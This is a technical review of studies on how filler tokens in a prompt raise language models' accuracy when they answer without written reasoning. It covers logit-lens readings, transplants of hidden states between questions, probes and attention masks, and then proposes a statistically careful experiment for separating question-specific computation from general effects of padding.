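The first fact is easiest to read at the label, which is an ordinary word rather than a dot. Some of the computation that appears to take place over meaningless dots therefore takes place on a word that the padded prompt happens to include. The sum is clearest at the answer position, which an unpadded prompt also has. On this task, the filler region seems mainly to hold the two facts, and the model adds them at or near the end.

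Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing where to look. They subtracted each token's average score across questions, which removes words that appear whatever the question is. They then added up the remaining scores over all filler positions and the upper half of the layers. For one question, evidently about boron (element 5) and neptunium (element 93), the top of the resulting list included:

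- the Chinese word for boron
- "Neptune" and "Np"
- the numbers 93 and 5
- "Californ", the beginning of "californium"
- "uranium"

Californium is element 98, the sum of 5 and 93. Its place on the list may be a coincidence, because the list also includes uranium, which is next to neptunium in the periodic table but has no role in the sum.

In DeepSeek V3, the hidden fact was among the top two numbers for 84.8% of questions that add a number to one fact. For sums of two facts, both were in the top two for 35.2% of questions in DeepSeek V3 and 74.1% in Kimi K2. A language model that interpreted the full lists did better, naming both facts in its top two guesses for 82.3% of questions for DeepSeek V3 and 90.0% for Kimi K2. When the researchers gave it the list from a different question, its success rate fell to almost zero, so the filler positions hold information about the particular question,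 not just the type of task.

The facts are also easier to read in the models that gain more from filler on these sums. The gain was 3 points for DeepSeek V3, about 8 for Kimi K2 and 9 for Kimi K2.5. In Kimi K2.5, both facts were in the top two for 80.6% of questions. We would expect this pattern if the gain came from the facts held at the filler positions, but three models are too few to establish it.

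The readings are reasonably robust. Most come from models compressed to four bits per weight, but an 8-bit version of DeepSeek V3 gave similar results. Another lens, which estimates how a change in the hidden state would affect later layers, also gave similar results. Both lenses can only detect content that corresponds to words or numbers in the vocabulary, so they could miss other kinds of computation.

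### Failed sums contain both facts but not the total

The same readings show where a sum goes wrong. The next table gives the share of questions for which the values were among the top two numbers, with ten dots as filler:

| Values among the top two numbers | DeepSeek V3, right answers | DeepSeek V3, wrong answers | Kimi K2, right answers | Kimi K2, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 34.0% | 55.4% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
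| The correct sum | 21.7% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.7% |

Both facts are easier to find when the model fails, because the sum does not displace them from the top two places. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve the facts but fail to combine them.

The absence of the correct sum is weak evidence by itself, since a model about to answer 79 instead of 80 will naturally hold 79 in its last layers. The presence of both facts is more informative, because it means poor recall cannot explain most of the failures. To raise scores on these sums, filler would have to help mainly with the addition.

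Having the facts at the filler positions is evidently not enough to get the sum right, since DeepSeek V3 still got 756 of the 1,000 sums wrong. The failures look much the same with or without filler, in that the facts are partly readable and the sum is absent.

Models fail differently on questions about capital cities. When DeepSeek V3 gave the wrong letter, the city's name was among the top two words 47.9% of the time, compared with 58.3% when it gave the right one. For Kimi K2, the figures were 41.6% and 57.5%. Some of these errors therefore come from failing to recall the city, so filler could help models retrieve facts on one task and calculate on another.

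### The same calculation spread over more positions

In the systems of equations, the model has no facts to recall, and every hidden value comes from calculation. One problem gives bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21 and asks for 2cad − 29. Solving it takes four steps: 50 → 100 → 79 → 158 → 129. For problems of this form, the lens found each value among DeepSeek V3's top five numbers at these rates:

| Value | In the example | Found in the top five |
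|---|---|---|
| Number given in the prompt | 50 | 21.9% |
| After the first multiplication | 100 | 41.8% |
| Middle variable | 79 | 94.8% |
| After the second multiplication | 158 | 85.6% |
| Answer | 129 | 65.0% |

At the filler positions, values the model must calculate are much easier to find than the number it could copy from the prompt. This counts against the idea that these positions hold only a copy of the question.

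Brauer and colleagues then compared where the values appeared under three conditions. With no filler, they all appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 dots, they followed the same order through the layers but were spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Computation over filler therefore looks like the model's usual single pass spread over more positions, rather than a silent chain of thought. This fits the theory that filler adds width but not depth, although the comparison is visual and covers only one task.

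It also leaves open how spreading out the calculation would help. Without padding, the two facts in each sum were harder to read and not clearly separated. One vector may have to hold several intermediate values at once, and extra positions could relieve the crowding. Alternatively, the model may repeat the same calculation at every position after the question, in which case the extra copies add nothing but the values would still be readable with the lens.

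### Swapping filler contents between questions

A value can be readable at a position without affecting the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek V3 uses what the filler positions hold by copying those contents from one question (the donor) to another (the target).

Suppose the target question is Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and the donor question is Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93 (42 + 93 = 135). At every layer, the researchers replace the target's keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's. The target's question, including the number 93, and its solved examples stay in place, so any shift towards 135 must come from the copied keys and values.

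To measure the push, Brauer and colleagues ranked all possible next tokens by probability and recorded the rank of the donor's answer. They also counted full swaps, in which the model gave the donor's answer.

| Task | Pairs | Donor answer's rank | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, 100 dots | 500 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
| System of equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
| Sum of two facts, first fact differs, 50 dots | 405 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |
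| Sum of two facts, second fact differs, 50 dots | 436 | 90 → about 32 | 2.8% |

The donor's answer rises sharply in every row. General damage to the target's calculation might make the target's own answer less likely, but it would not explain the rise in the donor's.

In a further check on the two-fact sums, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find the positions where each fact was readable, then transplanted only those. For the first fact, transplanting 12 of the 53 positions in the filler region produced 93% of the full rise in rank. Transplanting the other 41 raised the donor's answer by only 12 places and never caused a full swap. For the second fact, 16 positions produced 85% of the effect. The lens therefore identifies positions that matter to the answer, so its readings are probably not leftovers that the model ignores.

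Even so, the model's answer rarely changed to the donor's. The highest rate in the table is 13%. By comparison, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes similar swaps in a model trained to reason in hidden states instead of words. Replacing the state at any one of the first three positions changed the answer to the donor's in 72–90% of cases.

DeepSeek V3 seems to use the filler as one of several routes to the answer. The answer position can still attend to the target's own question, which may conflict with the donor's filler. On the equations, the transplant changed 34.7% of the answers, but most of the new answers were not the answer to either problem.

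These experiments show that the filler contents influence the answer, but not that they cause the uplift. Filler draws attention away from the question, so the model may need the relay only to recover information it would otherwise have read directly. Brauer and colleagues could have tested this by blocking the filler positions from attending to the question, but they did not.

### Patching one type of filler into another

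Baherwani and colleagues investigated why the type of filler matters to Qwen3-235B. When the model has to count the variables in a piece of code, animal names help it much more than Fibonacci numbers. The researchers used activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. They saved the states at the filler positions in a run with animal names and inserted them into a run with Fibonacci numbers. They then calculated how much of the accuracy gap this closed:

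recovery = (patched accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy) / (animal accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy).

A value of 1 means that the patch restored the full advantage of animal names. The result depended on the layer, of which the model has 94:

| Layer patched | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
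| 90 | −0.06 |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. But the high recovery at layer 0 is almost inevitable, because a hidden state there holds little more than the identity of its own token. The patch is therefore nearly the same as putting the animal names back in the prompt.

A patch at layer 30 still restores the whole advantage, while a patch at layer 70 restores none of it. Most of the useful information must therefore move from the filler to later parts of the prompt between those layers. Patching a single position has no meaningful effect, so the advantage depends on many filler positions together.

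This experiment swaps types of filler, whereas the transplants in DeepSeek V3 swapped questions. It shows that the advantage of animal names comes from the states at the filler positions. Those states could hold work on the code or put the model into a better general state.

### Predicting the answer from the filler states

Baherwani and colleagues also trained linear probes, classifiers that predict the correct count from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They averaged the states over the filler positions and trained a separate probe at each layer. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

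| Layer | No filler | Fibonacci numbers | Animal names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 15 | 48.7% | 50.0% | 59.3% |
| 30 | 53.3% | 54.0% | 67.3% |
| 45 | 41.3% | 51.3% | 60.7% |
| 60 | 56.7% | 53.3% | 65.3% |
| 75 | 56.0% | 54.7% | 70.0% |
| 90 | 48.0% | 44.7% | 69.3% |

At layer 0, probes on the filler states predict the answer no better than chance. By layer 15 they do much better, so information about the code must have reached the filler positions through attention. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3 both show this pattern. The filler that helps more also has states that are more informative about the answer, as expected if the model is doing question-specific computation.

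Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests that the test set had about 150 problems and that each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. The advantage of animal names over no filler at layer 60 could therefore be due to chance, but the gap appears at every layer from 15 up and reaches 21 points at layer 90.

The probe might be detecting a clue that correlates with the answer, such as the length of the code, rather than a count the model has computed. Baherwani and colleagues note that the model may not use the information at all.

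### Filler that cannot attend to the question

Masking, which sets chosen attention weights to zero, tests more directly whether filler positions must attend to the question for the filler to help. Baherwani and colleagues used it to stop the filler positions from attending to earlier parts of the prompt, but left the answer position able to attend to both the question and the filler.

The researchers tested Qwen3-235B on 1,000 four-digit multiplications. The main results, grouped by the number of solved examples in the prompt, were:

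| Examples | Filler | Text hidden from the filler | No filler | Filler, no mask | Filler, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | count | everything before it | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| 0 | count | everything before it | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| 0 | count | the question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| 10 | digits of pi | the solved examples | 70.3% | 69.8% | 69.1% |
| 10 | count | the solved examples | 70.3% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
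| 10 | random numbers | the question | 63.9% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| 10 | random numbers | everything before it | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

In the first row, filler raises accuracy by 3.6 points. When the filler cannot attend to anything before it, accuracy still rises by 3.4 points, so those 3.4 points cannot come from question-specific computation at the filler positions.

A difference of that size on 1,000 problems could be partly luck, but other evidence supports it. Filler raised the average log-probability of the correct answer by 0.630 without the mask and 0.641 with it. In both cases, the model gave the correct answer nearly twice the probability that it did without filler. The two other tests without examples show larger gains, of 5.4 and 8.3 points, which the masks did not remove. Across the three tests, the average scores with masked and unmasked filler were within 0.2 points of each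 other.

The results with ten examples are less decisive. Digits of pi and counting did not raise accuracy, so there was no gain for a mask to remove, and those masks hid only the solved examples, not the question. Random numbers raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in the table, and the gain remained when the filler could not attend to the question. Each of these gains is small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that the effect is limited to prompts without examples.

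Baherwani and colleagues tested which connections matter by blocking some of them. In prompts without solved examples, accuracy fell most, from 50.8% to 48.1%, when filler tokens could not attend to one another. The researchers take this as a sign that the filler tokens build on each other. However, repeated runs of the same prompt with no connections blocked scored between 47.2% and 50.8%, so the 2.7-point drop is within the normal variation.

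### What could help when the filler is the same for every question

When the mask hides all earlier text, the filler vectors are essentially the same for every multiplication problem, so the gain must come from their general effect on the rest of the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that changes in attention or position explain it. For example, the filler might act as an attention sink, or it might rescale and shift the attention output, as Shi and colleagues propose for filler before the question. The masking results do not distinguish between these possibilities.

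Masking filler can also lower scores beyond any effect of the filler itself, because hidden tokens leave a gap in the position numbers that does not occur in training. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 visible filler tokens, and 53.9% when a mask hid those tokens from the model.

Baherwani and colleagues masked the question from the filler, rather than the filler from the model. This mask also creates an unfamiliar situation for the model, but any harm from that would have lowered the masked scores, so it cannot explain why the gain survived. If the scores had dropped under masking, the cause would have been less clear, because the drop could have come from the unfamiliar situation instead of lost computation.

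The mask could conceivably remove one benefit of filler and create another that ordinary filler doesn't have. When the filler cannot attend to any earlier text, its first token is in the same situation as the first token of a document, which often becomes an attention sink. But the gain also survived when the mask hid only the question and left the system prompt visible, which makes this explanation less likely.

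### How far the two studies conflict

The studies differ in almost every respect that earlier experiments found to matter:

| | Brauer and colleagues | Baherwani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2; attention and transplants in DeepSeek V3 only | Qwen3-235B |
| Tasks | recalled facts, sums, letters and equations | variable counting for patching and probes; multiplication for masks |
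| Solved examples | 5 | 10 for patching and probes; 0 or 10 for masks |
| Place of the filler | user's message | model's own reply |
| Swapped filler contents between questions | yes | no |
| Hid the question from the filler | no | yes |

Their central findings can both be true, even of the same model. DeepSeek V3 might store facts in the dots and rely on them for its answer, while its higher score comes from a general effect of the extra tokens. Qwen3-235B might pass part of a multiplication through the filler when it can, yet do just as well when it can't. The transplants show that the model uses the filler's contents, and the masks test whether the higher score depends on them. No one has yet reported both tests on the same model and task.

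The Qwen result may not apply to DeepSeek V3. Masking preserved gains of 3 to 8 points in Qwen, whereas filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on the equations by 30 points, so a general effect would have to be much stronger to explain the DeepSeek result. That is possible, since random vectors raised one small model's maths score by 27 points in *From Noise to Diversity*. But that model could write out its working and had to overcome an unfamiliar chat format, whereas DeepSeek V3 had to answer immediately and was given five examples of the required format.

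The variable-counting results in Qwen also remain unexplained. Probes found information about the code at the filler positions, and the filler that helped most held the most information. But the masking experiments covered only multiplication, so it is unknown whether filler needs to attend to the code to help with counting. Even within Qwen3-235B, filler may help with different tasks for different reasons.

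### An experiment that removes the uplift

An experiment in *The Temporal Residual* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the contents of the filler positions cause the uplift. The paper describes a way to add latent feedback to an existing language model, so that it carries a hidden state forward from one position to the next. The researchers fine-tuned this model and an ordinary version on reasoning text in which filler replaced 25–90% of each written solution, then tested how accurately both models answered after different amounts of filler.

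The feedback model and the ordinary model were equally accurate when they answered immediately. With 1,024 filler tokens, the feedback model gained 10.3 points and the ordinary model lost 1.7. The researchers then kept the filler but set the carried state to zero at those positions. The feedback model's accuracy fell by 11.7 points, to 1.4 points below its immediate-answer score. The gain therefore depended on what the model carried through the filler, not on the extra tokens themselves. Setting the state to zero may have done some harm of its own, but the 1.4-point shortfall suggests that it did little.

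This result comes from one training run of each model. The feedback lets the model pass results from one filler position to the next, which ordinary transformers cannot do, so more filler can support more steps in sequence. The ordinary model gained nothing from filler, even though it was trained on the same kind of data, and neither model gained without training on filler. The experiment therefore does not explain why filler helps DeepSeek V3 or Claude, which, as far as is known, have no such feedback and were not trained on filler.

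## How to design a test that separates the explanations

Most studies of padding vary one or two features of the prompt, and they use different models and tasks, so their results are hard to combine. A single experiment could vary all the relevant features on the same model and kind of problem. Each explanation would then predict a different pattern of score gains.

### Problems that differ only in their structure

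If filler adds width but not depth, it should help more with problems whose parts a model can solve side by side. Testing this requires parallel and serial problems of equal length. One way to get them is to define an operation a ∘ b as the remainder after dividing a² + b by 7. The same four numbers then give two problems, depending on the brackets:

- parallel: (2 ∘ 5) ∘ (3 ∘ 4) = 2 ∘ 6 = 3
- serial: ((2 ∘ 5) ∘ 3) ∘ 4 = (2 ∘ 3) ∘ 4 = 0 ∘ 4 = 4

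With eight numbers, both versions have seven operations and six pairs of brackets, but the parallel one takes three rounds and the serial one takes seven steps in a row. The squaring stops a model from ignoring the brackets and adding the numbers in any order, as it could with plain addition. The chain is still not perfectly serial, because a model with enough positions could work out the second half for all seven possible starting values.

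The experiment should include chains of several lengths, such as 4, 8 and 16 numbers, because filler may well help with short ones. Filler helped DeepSeek V3 far more with Brauer and colleagues' four-step equations than with sums of two facts, which look more parallel. The depth limit predicts only that the gain disappears when a chain needs more steps than the layers allow.

Training the model on a random half of the problems, with their answers, supplies the leaked ones.

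### Five prompts for every problem

Each problem appears in five versions of the prompt, all ending with the same answer prefill:

1. no padding
2. a count from 1 to 100 before the problem
3. the same count after the problem
4. the same count after the problem, with a mask that stops it from attending to the problem
5. further copies of the problem, with about as many tokens as the count

The experimenter runs all five with no solved examples and with ten, on fresh and leaked problems, and with parallel and serial structure. This gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 cells for each problem length.

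Any text between the problem and the count, such as a "Filler:" label, can attend to the problem and pass information on to the count, so the mask must hide that text from the count as well, in every layer. Brauer and colleagues found that the first fact of a sum was most readable at the "Filler:" label. A further run should hide irrelevant text, such as one of the solved examples, from the count to show whether masking itself harms performance.

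The unpadded prompt should also be run twice, because any difference in score between two identical runs shows how much scores move by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

### What each explanation predicts

The first four rows of the table give the predicted uplift over the unpadded prompt. The last three show how that uplift should change with the other features.

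| | Question-specific computation | General change of state | Format or cue | Recall of leaked answers | Scoring fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler before | none | some | some | either | either |
| Filler after | some | some | some | some | some |
| Filler after, masked | none | some | some | either | some |
| Question repeats | some | some | some | some | either |
| Ten examples instead of none | similar | similar | smaller | similar | smaller |
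| Fresh problems instead of leaked | similar | similar | similar | none | similar |
| Serial problems instead of parallel | smaller | similar | similar | similar | either |

Combining the rows gives each explanation's prediction for any cell. For example, when the filler is masked and the model gets fresh, parallel problems with ten examples, question-specific computation predicts no improvement in scores, a general change of state predicts some, and a format effect predicts a little.

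No single row is enough to identify the explanation. If a model merely benefits from a gap between question and answer, filler before the question will not help. Question-specific computation would give the same result, so the experimenter needs the mask to distinguish the two. If filler helps recall, the gain may or may not survive the mask, because a model might retrieve an answer at the filler positions or at the question itself. Scoring faults can produce almost any pattern, so the experimenter needs to check the invalid responses in each cell before interpreting the scores.

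Only the 8 masked cells require open weights. Another 16 cells use leaked problems without a mask and require permission to train the model, which some companies sell for their commercial models. The remaining 16, with fresh problems and no mask, can run on any commercial model that accepts an answer prefill. Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore be used to compare filler before and after the question, but separating question-specific from general effects requires an open-weights model such as DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3-235B.

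### Why the same problems must appear in every condition

If padded and unpadded prompts contained different problems, one set might happen to be easier. Using the same problems removes that risk and makes the test more sensitive, because a model tends to find the same problems hard with and without padding. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference in score on each problem. For n problems with differences dᵢ, the paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

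t = d̄ / (s / √n),

where d̄ is the average and s is the standard deviation of the differences. A value beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level when n is large.

When every answer is simply right or wrong, McNemar's test does nearly the same job. It ignores problems with the same result in both conditions and counts the rest. If b problems went from wrong to right with padding and c went from right to wrong, then

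χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If padding had no effect, answers that changed would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Brauer and colleagues report that counting filler turned 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 two-fact sums from wrong to right, with a p-value of about 0.0005 on McNemar's test. They do not report the reverse changes, but the p-value reveals them. It corresponds to a χ² of about 12.1, and solving (135 − c)² / (135 + c) = 12.1 puts c between 83 and 84. Taking 83, and using the unpadded accuracy of 21.1%, the full results were approximately:

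| | Right with filler | Wrong with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Right without filler | 234 | 83 |
| Wrong without filler | 135 | 1,048 |

The net gain is 52 problems, or 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.0 points that Brauer and colleagues report for dots. Its paired standard error is 0.98 points, which gives t = 3.5. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to 1.53 points and the p-value to about 0.02, so the same answers would provide much weaker evidence.

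If filler never did any harm, all 83 changes from right to wrong would be random variation, and so would a similar number of the 135 changes from wrong to right. The figure of 9% "flipping" from wrong to right is therefore a poor measure of how many sums the filler helped to solve.

Both tests assume that the problems are independent, but these sums are not. They draw on only 90 elements, so each element appears in about 33 sums, and a change in how well the model recalls tungsten would affect all of tungsten's sums. Miller shows that ignoring such groups can understate the standard error of a single score by a factor of three. The effect on a difference between two scores may be smaller, but a careful analyst would still resample whole elements instead of individual sums. The generated ∘ problems avoid this difficulty because they share no facts.

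### How many problems a 3-point gain needs

The required number depends mostly on how many answers change between conditions. Let f be the share that change in either direction and δ the true uplift. To detect the uplift 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, the test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − δ²) / δ².

In the two-fact sums, 218 of 1,500 answers changed, so f, the share of answers that changed, is 0.145. The formula then gives about 1,260 problems to detect a 3-point gain when both conditions use the same problems. If the conditions used different problems, the experimenter would need about 3,000 for each. Miller gets 969 problems for a 3-point difference in an example with somewhat different assumptions.

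By the same formula, the 907 competition problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* are enough to reliably detect a gain of about 3.2 points or more for Opus 4.5, so a null result would not rule out a gain of 1 or 2 points.

Comparing two uplifts takes more data than measuring one. If one uplift comes from leaked problems and the other from fresh ones, the comparison includes the random errors of both, so detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,500 problems in each set. With parallel and serial versions of both, the experiment needs four sets, or 10,000 problems. Ten prompts per problem produce 100,000 responses at one problem length, not far above the 71,000 that researchers collected for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing masked and unmasked filler takes less data because both use the same problems.

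Showing that masking makes *no* difference is harder, because a non-significant result might only mean that the test was too small. The experimenter should choose a margin in advance, such as 1.5 points, and test whether the difference lies within it. If masking has no effect and answers change as often as in the two-fact sums, the experimenter would need about 5,500 problems for an 80% chance of passing that test.

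Collecting several answers to each problem can reduce these numbers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise caused by variation in a model's answers from noise caused by the choice of problems. In comparisons between pairs of models, variation in the answers usually contributed more noise. On a coding test with 164 problems, averaging over repeated answers cut the smallest detectable difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Comparing one model with itself should benefit at least as much. Averaged scores are no longer simply right or wrong, so the t-test replaces McNemar's test.

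For an open model, the experimenter can record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer instead of sampling answers. Miller recommends this for tests without written reasoning and calculates that it would remove two thirds of the variance in a simple case. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness to reduce variance, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the noise between problems.

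### Why the best of many fillers looks too good

A researcher who doesn't know which filler suits a model will try several. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 types of filler at three lengths on Qwen3-235B, for 51 combinations in all, and reported results across the whole range. Someone who ran the same search and reported only the best result would overstate the uplift.

Suppose none of the 51 combinations has any effect, and each padded score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 17 will appear to add 1.8 points, and the best of 51 will appear to add 2.3. If the fillers' errors are correlated, the best score will be inflated less. A larger test also reduces the inflation, but halving the error takes four times as many problems.

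The same bias affects rankings of models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that it inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points on 14 benchmarks. They also split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The leading score on the first half was off by 2.4 points on average.

Splitting the problems corrects the bias for padding too:

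1. Divide the problems at random into halves A and B.
2. Try every filler on A and choose the best.
3. Measure that filler's uplift on B only.
4. Choose again on B, measure on A, and average the two uplifts.

Suppose all 51 combinations truly add 2 points. With 500 problems in each half, A and B, and an error of 1.4 points, the combination that scores best on A will seem to add about 5.2 points. On B, the same combination will add 2 on average, because luck on A doesn't carry over to B. Repeating the test with the halves swapped lets every problem contribute to the final estimate.

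If A and B favour different fillers, the average measures the whole procedure of searching for a filler and then using the winner, rather than either filler alone. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that this is the right thing to measure after a search over prompts. They repeat the split many times so that the result does not depend on one division.

Testing many models also makes it more likely that some p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers Holm's procedure, which corrects for this by testing the p-values in order, starting with the smallest. With 17 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/17, the next below 0.05/16, and so on until one fails. In Greenblatt's 17 filler comparisons for competition maths, five gains remain significant after this correction: those of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro,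 Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The gains of Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.2 do not.

### Splitting an uplift into two parts

With masked filler in the experiment, the total uplift is the sum of two differences:

(filler − no padding) = (filler − masked filler) + (masked filler − no padding).

The difference between filler and masked filler estimates the part that depends on the question. The rest is general, since masked filler cannot carry out any work on the question. The following scores are invented, for fresh problems of eight numbers with 2,500 problems in each row:

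| Problems | Examples | No padding | Masked filler | Filler | Total uplift | Question-specific part | General part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 10 | 40% | 44% | 52% | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Serial | 10 | 30% | 34% | 35% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Parallel | 0 | 24% | 36% | 43% | 19 | 7 | 12 |
| Serial | 0 | 18% | 30% | 31% | 13 | 1 | 12 |

Comparing only the total gains would be misleading. Filler adds 13 points on serial problems without examples, almost all of it general, and 12 points on parallel problems with examples, most of it question-specific.

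The question-specific part is large for parallel problems and close to zero for serial ones, regardless of the number of examples. The general part falls from 12 points to 4 when the prompt contains examples, and does not depend on the structure of the problem. This pattern would suggest that filler both lets the model do useful extra computation and makes up for an unfamiliar format. If 15% of answers change between conditions, each part has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the 8-point part is clearly above zero but the 1-point part could be zero.

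### When the two parts do not add up

The split works only if the two effects are independent. They may instead rescue many of the same problems, as in this invented case:

| | No general change | General change |
|---|---|---|
| No question-specific work | 40% | 46% |
| Question-specific work | 48% | 49% |

The model scores 40% without padding, 46% with masked filler and 49% with ordinary filler, so the experimenter attributes 6 points to the general change and 3 to question-specific work. But question-specific work alone would have raised the score by 8 points, to 48%, and the general change would then have added only 1. Both ways of dividing the 9 points are arithmetically correct. The two effects overlap by 5 points (49 − 46 − 48 + 40 = −5), but the experimenter cannot calculate this because no prompt produces question-specific work without the general change.

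The effects can also depend on each other. Suppose the bottom row showed 40% and 50%, and masked filler scored 42%. The split would attribute 8 of the 10 points to question-specific work, even though that work would add nothing to the score without the general change.

With an open model, the experimenter can roughly estimate the missing cell by measuring how masked filler shifts the average hidden state outside the filler, then subtracting that shift while the model uses ordinary filler. This could remove most of the general change and leave the question-specific computation, although the subtraction may itself disrupt the model.

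A model might also do part of a calculation at the filler positions when it can, and elsewhere when a mask prevents this. The split would then assign nothing to the question-specific work done at the filler positions, and the experimenter would have to swap filler contents between questions to detect that work.

The opposite error can occur if masking harms the model, because the lost points would be wrongly attributed to question-specific information. One check is to leave attention unchanged and replace the keys and values at each filler position with their averages over many other questions. This removes information specific to the question while keeping what is common to all questions. If averaging and masking give similar splits between question-specific and general effects, damage from either method is less likely to explain the result.

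### Which score to report

The plain score is the fair measure of how a model performs when people use it without padding, and the right one to compare with earlier unpadded results. The padded score is better for measuring how much the model can work out without writing its reasoning down. A plain score can seriously underestimate this, as it did for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic.

The meaning of the padded score depends on why padding raises it. If padding only compensates for an unfamiliar format, the padded score is the better measure of an ability the model already had, and the plain score partly reflects a badly chosen test. If the gain comes from question-specific computation, the padded score measures the model with extra computation, so a report should state how many tokens the padding added. When the cause is unknown, a report should give both scores, the number of answers that changed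 from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and every type and length of padding the researchers tried.

A test that compares models should run the same search for the best type and amount of filler on each one. Greenblatt tuned the amount of padding only on Anthropic's models, which may have put other companies' models at a disadvantage. Baherwani and colleagues used a count to 100 as the filler for all 13 models, although other fillers worked better for Qwen3-235B. They present the comparison as evidence of how each model responds to filler, not as a ranking.

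If researchers try 51 fillers on one model and only one on another, the first model is more likely to get a filler that truly suits it. Scoring the chosen fillers on separate problems keeps lucky picks from inflating the scores, but it doesn't remove this advantage. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at equal search budgets. For padding, this means trying the same filler types and lengths on every model, choosing the best filler for each model, and scoring all the chosen fillers on the same unused problems.
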